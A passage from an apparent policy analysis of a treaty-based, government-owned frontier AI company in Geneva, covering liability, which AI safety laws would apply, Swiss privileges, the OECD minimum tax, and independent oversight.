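The charter could make the member states pay, in proportion to their shares, any damages that the company's insurance doesn't cover. If the company had €1 billion of cover and lost a €1.5 billion copyright case, the states would owe the other €500 million. Since the governments hold 90 per cent of the capital between them, a state with 15 per cent would pay a sixth of that, or about €83 million. The guarantee matters because insurers often refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, which could include knowingly using pirated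 books.

California is seeking an order that would change how OpenAI tests its models, and neither money nor arbitration would replace it. Founders will understandably resist letting a foreign court direct their laboratory. But somebody has to be able to stop a dangerous test, so if they exclude the courts, they should give that power to the inspector. Governments outside the treaty should also be able to bring complaints to the inspector, because a model that escapes may do damage in their territory.

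### Which AI laws would apply

An override clause displaces only the host state's law. Whether other countries' AI laws apply to the company would depend on their wording, and most are broad enough to cover it.

| Law | What falls within its scope | Would it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Any "person" who trains a frontier model | Yes, as written |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Yes, if the company offers one there |
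| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models that people in Illinois can use | Yes, if people there can use one |
| EU AI Act | Providers that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever they are based | Yes, if it sells there |
| US chip export controls | American chips, and many foreign ones made with American technology | Yes, to its chips |

#### The three American state laws

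All three state laws are aimed at very large models, which California and Illinois define as those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Under SB 53, a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

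SB 53 has no territorial limit, so as written it would apply even if the company never sold anything in California. New York's law has a territorial limit, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* suggests that this could protect the law from a constitutional challenge over interstate commerce. SB 53 is presumably more exposed to that challenge, and California would find it hard to collect a penalty from a company with no assets or customers in the state.

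MultiState also notes that New York excluded distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. The company could keep its frontier model in Geneva and sell New Yorkers access only to a distilled version. New York's law would then probably not apply, although the company would still count as a frontier developer in California because it had trained the original.

The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White, lawyers at Wiley Rein. Illinois adds an annual audit by an independent third party, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The audits begin in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three laws cover effectively every major frontier developer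 in the world.

Some of these duties would conflict with the company's privileges. An Illinois auditor would need to see files that the charter makes inviolable, so the company would have to waive that protection. The text of SB 53 in AGORA allows a developer to leave out information that would endanger US national security, but it does not mention the security of other countries. If one of the twelve governments wanted to keep a military weakness out of a published report, the company would have to rely on the exceptions for cybersecurity, public safety and trade secrets. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for safety who report a serious danger to the attorney general, but a strict secrecy clause in the charter might punish them.

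The United States could remove these conflicts by joining the treaty. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so a treaty with the force of federal law could exempt the company. Congress would then have to decide whether a company partly owned by foreign governments should follow fewer rules than OpenAI or Anthropic.

#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's definition of a provider covers public authorities and other bodies as well as companies. Article 2 exempts international organisations only when they use AI under certain agreements on law enforcement and judicial cooperation, so recognition as an international organisation would not exempt the company when it sold access to its models.

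The maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With a turnover of €8 billion, the company could face a fine of €240 million. EU countries among the founders could not exempt it through the treaty, because they cannot set aside EU law by agreement with Switzerland.

#### Chip export controls

An American chip remains subject to US export controls after it reaches Geneva, so the company might need a licence to move it to another country or let certain customers use it. Whether it needs one depends on the type of chip, where it is going, who will use it and for what.

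Immunity from seizure would not help if the United States refused to allow more chips to be sold to the company, because the company would not yet own those chips. Washington could also make a licence conditional on inspections, which the company would have to accept despite its inviolable premises. These controls could influence who joins. If one of the twelve founders were a country the United States restricts, the other eleven might have to choose between that partner and their chip supply.

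### Tax

#### What Switzerland can offer

The Swiss Federal Assembly's Act lets the government grant privileges to several classes of international body. The Swiss Federal Council's *Host State Ordinance* (2007) sets out what each class can receive. These are the classes the company might fit:

| Class | Specific conditions | What the government may grant |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental organisation | None beyond the general ones | Full range of privileges |
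| International institution | Similar structure, governmental functions and international recognition | Full range of privileges |
| Body established under a treaty | The treaty gives it tasks to help carry out the treaty | Full range of privileges |
| Quasi-governmental organisation | Mostly public members, similar structure, works in at least two states | Tax exemptions, inviolable archives and free movement of funds |
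| Other international body | Exceptional cases with a key international role and close links to states or organisations | Full range of privileges |

The full range of privileges and immunities includes exemption from direct and indirect taxes, immunity from suit and inviolable premises. A quasi-governmental organisation gets the tax exemptions but no immunity from suit, though its directors can receive immunity for their official acts. Immunity for an AI developer's directors would undermine the rule that they are personally liable if they ignore the safety mandate, so the charter should exclude it.

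The company would fit best in the class of bodies established under a treaty. But bodies in every class must also meet general conditions in Article 6 of the Act, including that their purposes are "not for profit". A company that pays dividends to private investors would probably fail this test. One owned only by governments might pass, since an organisation can earn profits without having profit as its purpose, as the BIS does.

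The founders could avoid the problem by putting the tax exemption in the treaty itself. Under Article 1, the Act does not affect privileges that arise from international law. The Swiss Parliament would presumably have to approve such a treaty, and opponents might be able to force a referendum. The advantage is that the government could not withdraw a treaty exemption without the other founders' consent, whereas under Article 31 it can revoke privileges it has granted under the Act if it finds abuse.

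The privileges could also affect recruitment. Switzerland can exempt foreign staff from its entry and residence rules, which would help a company that hires researchers from around the world. But staff of a privileged body may take outside work only in exceptional cases, for up to ten hours a week. The Ordinance doesn't allow that work to be commercial, so a researcher could teach a course but not advise a start-up.

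#### The 15 per cent minimum tax

A company with a Swiss exemption could still owe tax, because many countries now apply a minimum tax to large international companies. The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from Digitalisation of the Economy* (2021) contains the model rules, which apply to groups that operate in more than one country and had annual revenue of at least €750 million in two of the previous four years. A group that pays less than 15 per cent on its profits in one country owes a top-up tax.

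A new company would have a few years' grace. If its revenue in its first four years was €200 million, €700 million, €1.5 billion and €4 billion, the rules would first apply in year five.

International organisations are exempt from the minimum tax if they meet a strict definition. The body must be an intergovernmental organisation or wholly owned by one, consist primarily of governments, and have a headquarters agreement or something similar. The law or the body's own documents must also prevent its income from "inuring to the benefit of private persons". The definition sets no minimum amount, so on its wording even a 1 per cent private stake with a right to dividends would disqualify the company. The BIS would have had the same problem before it bought out its private shareholders in 2001.

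For a company that is not exempt, the calculation is:

top-up tax = (15% − effective tax rate) × (profit − allowance)

The allowance is based on the company's wage bill and the value of its buildings and equipment in the country. It will be 5 per cent of each once the transitional rates end.

Say the company earns €2 billion in Switzerland, where it pays €600 million in wages and has €4 billion of buildings and equipment. Its allowance is €30 million plus €200 million, which leaves €1.77 billion subject to the top-up. The table compares it with a private rival that has the same figures and pays Swiss profit tax at an assumed 14 per cent. Amounts are in millions of euros.

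| Company | Swiss profit tax | Top-up tax | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Private rival | 280.0 | 17.7 | 297.7 |
| Treaty company with private investors | 0 | 265.5 | 265.5 |
| Treaty company owned only by governments | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exemption saves the company €32.2 million a year with private investors, but would save €297.7 million without them if the company also met the other conditions for an international organisation.

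Switzerland might not receive the top-up, because a treaty exemption from all direct taxes would probably cover the Swiss minimum tax too. Under the OECD rules, other countries where the company has staff or equipment, such as the member state with the second data centre, could then collect the money instead.

#### Whether private capital is worth it

Suppose the investors paid €3 billion for their 10 per cent. After the top-up, the company has €1,734.5 million of profit left. The investors' share is about €173 million and the governments' share is about €1,561 million.

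If the company had borrowed the €3 billion at 4 per cent instead, it would pay €120 million in interest and no top-up tax. The governments would keep €1,880 million, or about €319 million more each year. This assumes that interest at a market rate does not count as private benefit. That seems reasonable, since lenders are owed interest whether or not the company makes a profit, but the founders should get it confirmed in advance.

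Shares still have a clear advantage over bonds because shareholders absorb losses, while a company must repay its bonds even if its models fail. Founders who expect years of losses might therefore prefer private shareholders at first and buy them out once the company becomes profitable. They would need to agree on the buyout price formula before anyone invested.

### Independence and outside checks

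The founders would have good reasons to want these privileges. Without them, the Swiss government could raise the company's taxes, change the rules for its board or demand a copy of its best model. The other eleven governments would then depend on Switzerland's goodwill. They might refuse to pool their money and chips, or each might insist on its own data centre.

But the same privileges would remove people who could catch the company's mistakes. California's attorney general can sue OpenAI without costing the state any dividends. The twelve governments would both supervise the company and profit from its sales. If a safety test threatened a €2 billion product, they would have a financial reason to accept the company's explanation. An inspector whom those governments appoint and pay is a weaker check than a court, even if the inspector serves a long fixed term.

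The protections that secure independence are fairly narrow. The company needs its own rules on governance and insolvency, and protection from government interference with its weights and chips. It has much less need for immunity from lawsuits by people it has harmed, and Urenco operates without it.

A tax exemption is the hardest privilege to justify, because it would favour the company over private rivals. A government-owned company that saved €297.7 million a year in tax could charge its customers that much less in total and win them from a competitor with better models. The founders could instead adapt Eurofima's principle of tax neutrality and have the company pay the tax an ordinary Swiss company would owe.

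The other eleven governments might object if all that money went to Switzerland. The treaty could instead have the company pay it into a common fund and divide the fund among the governments by shareholding, as long as tax authorities accepted the payment as a tax. If governments owned all the shares, a government with 10 per cent would receive about €30 million a year. The company would have no tax advantage over its rivals.
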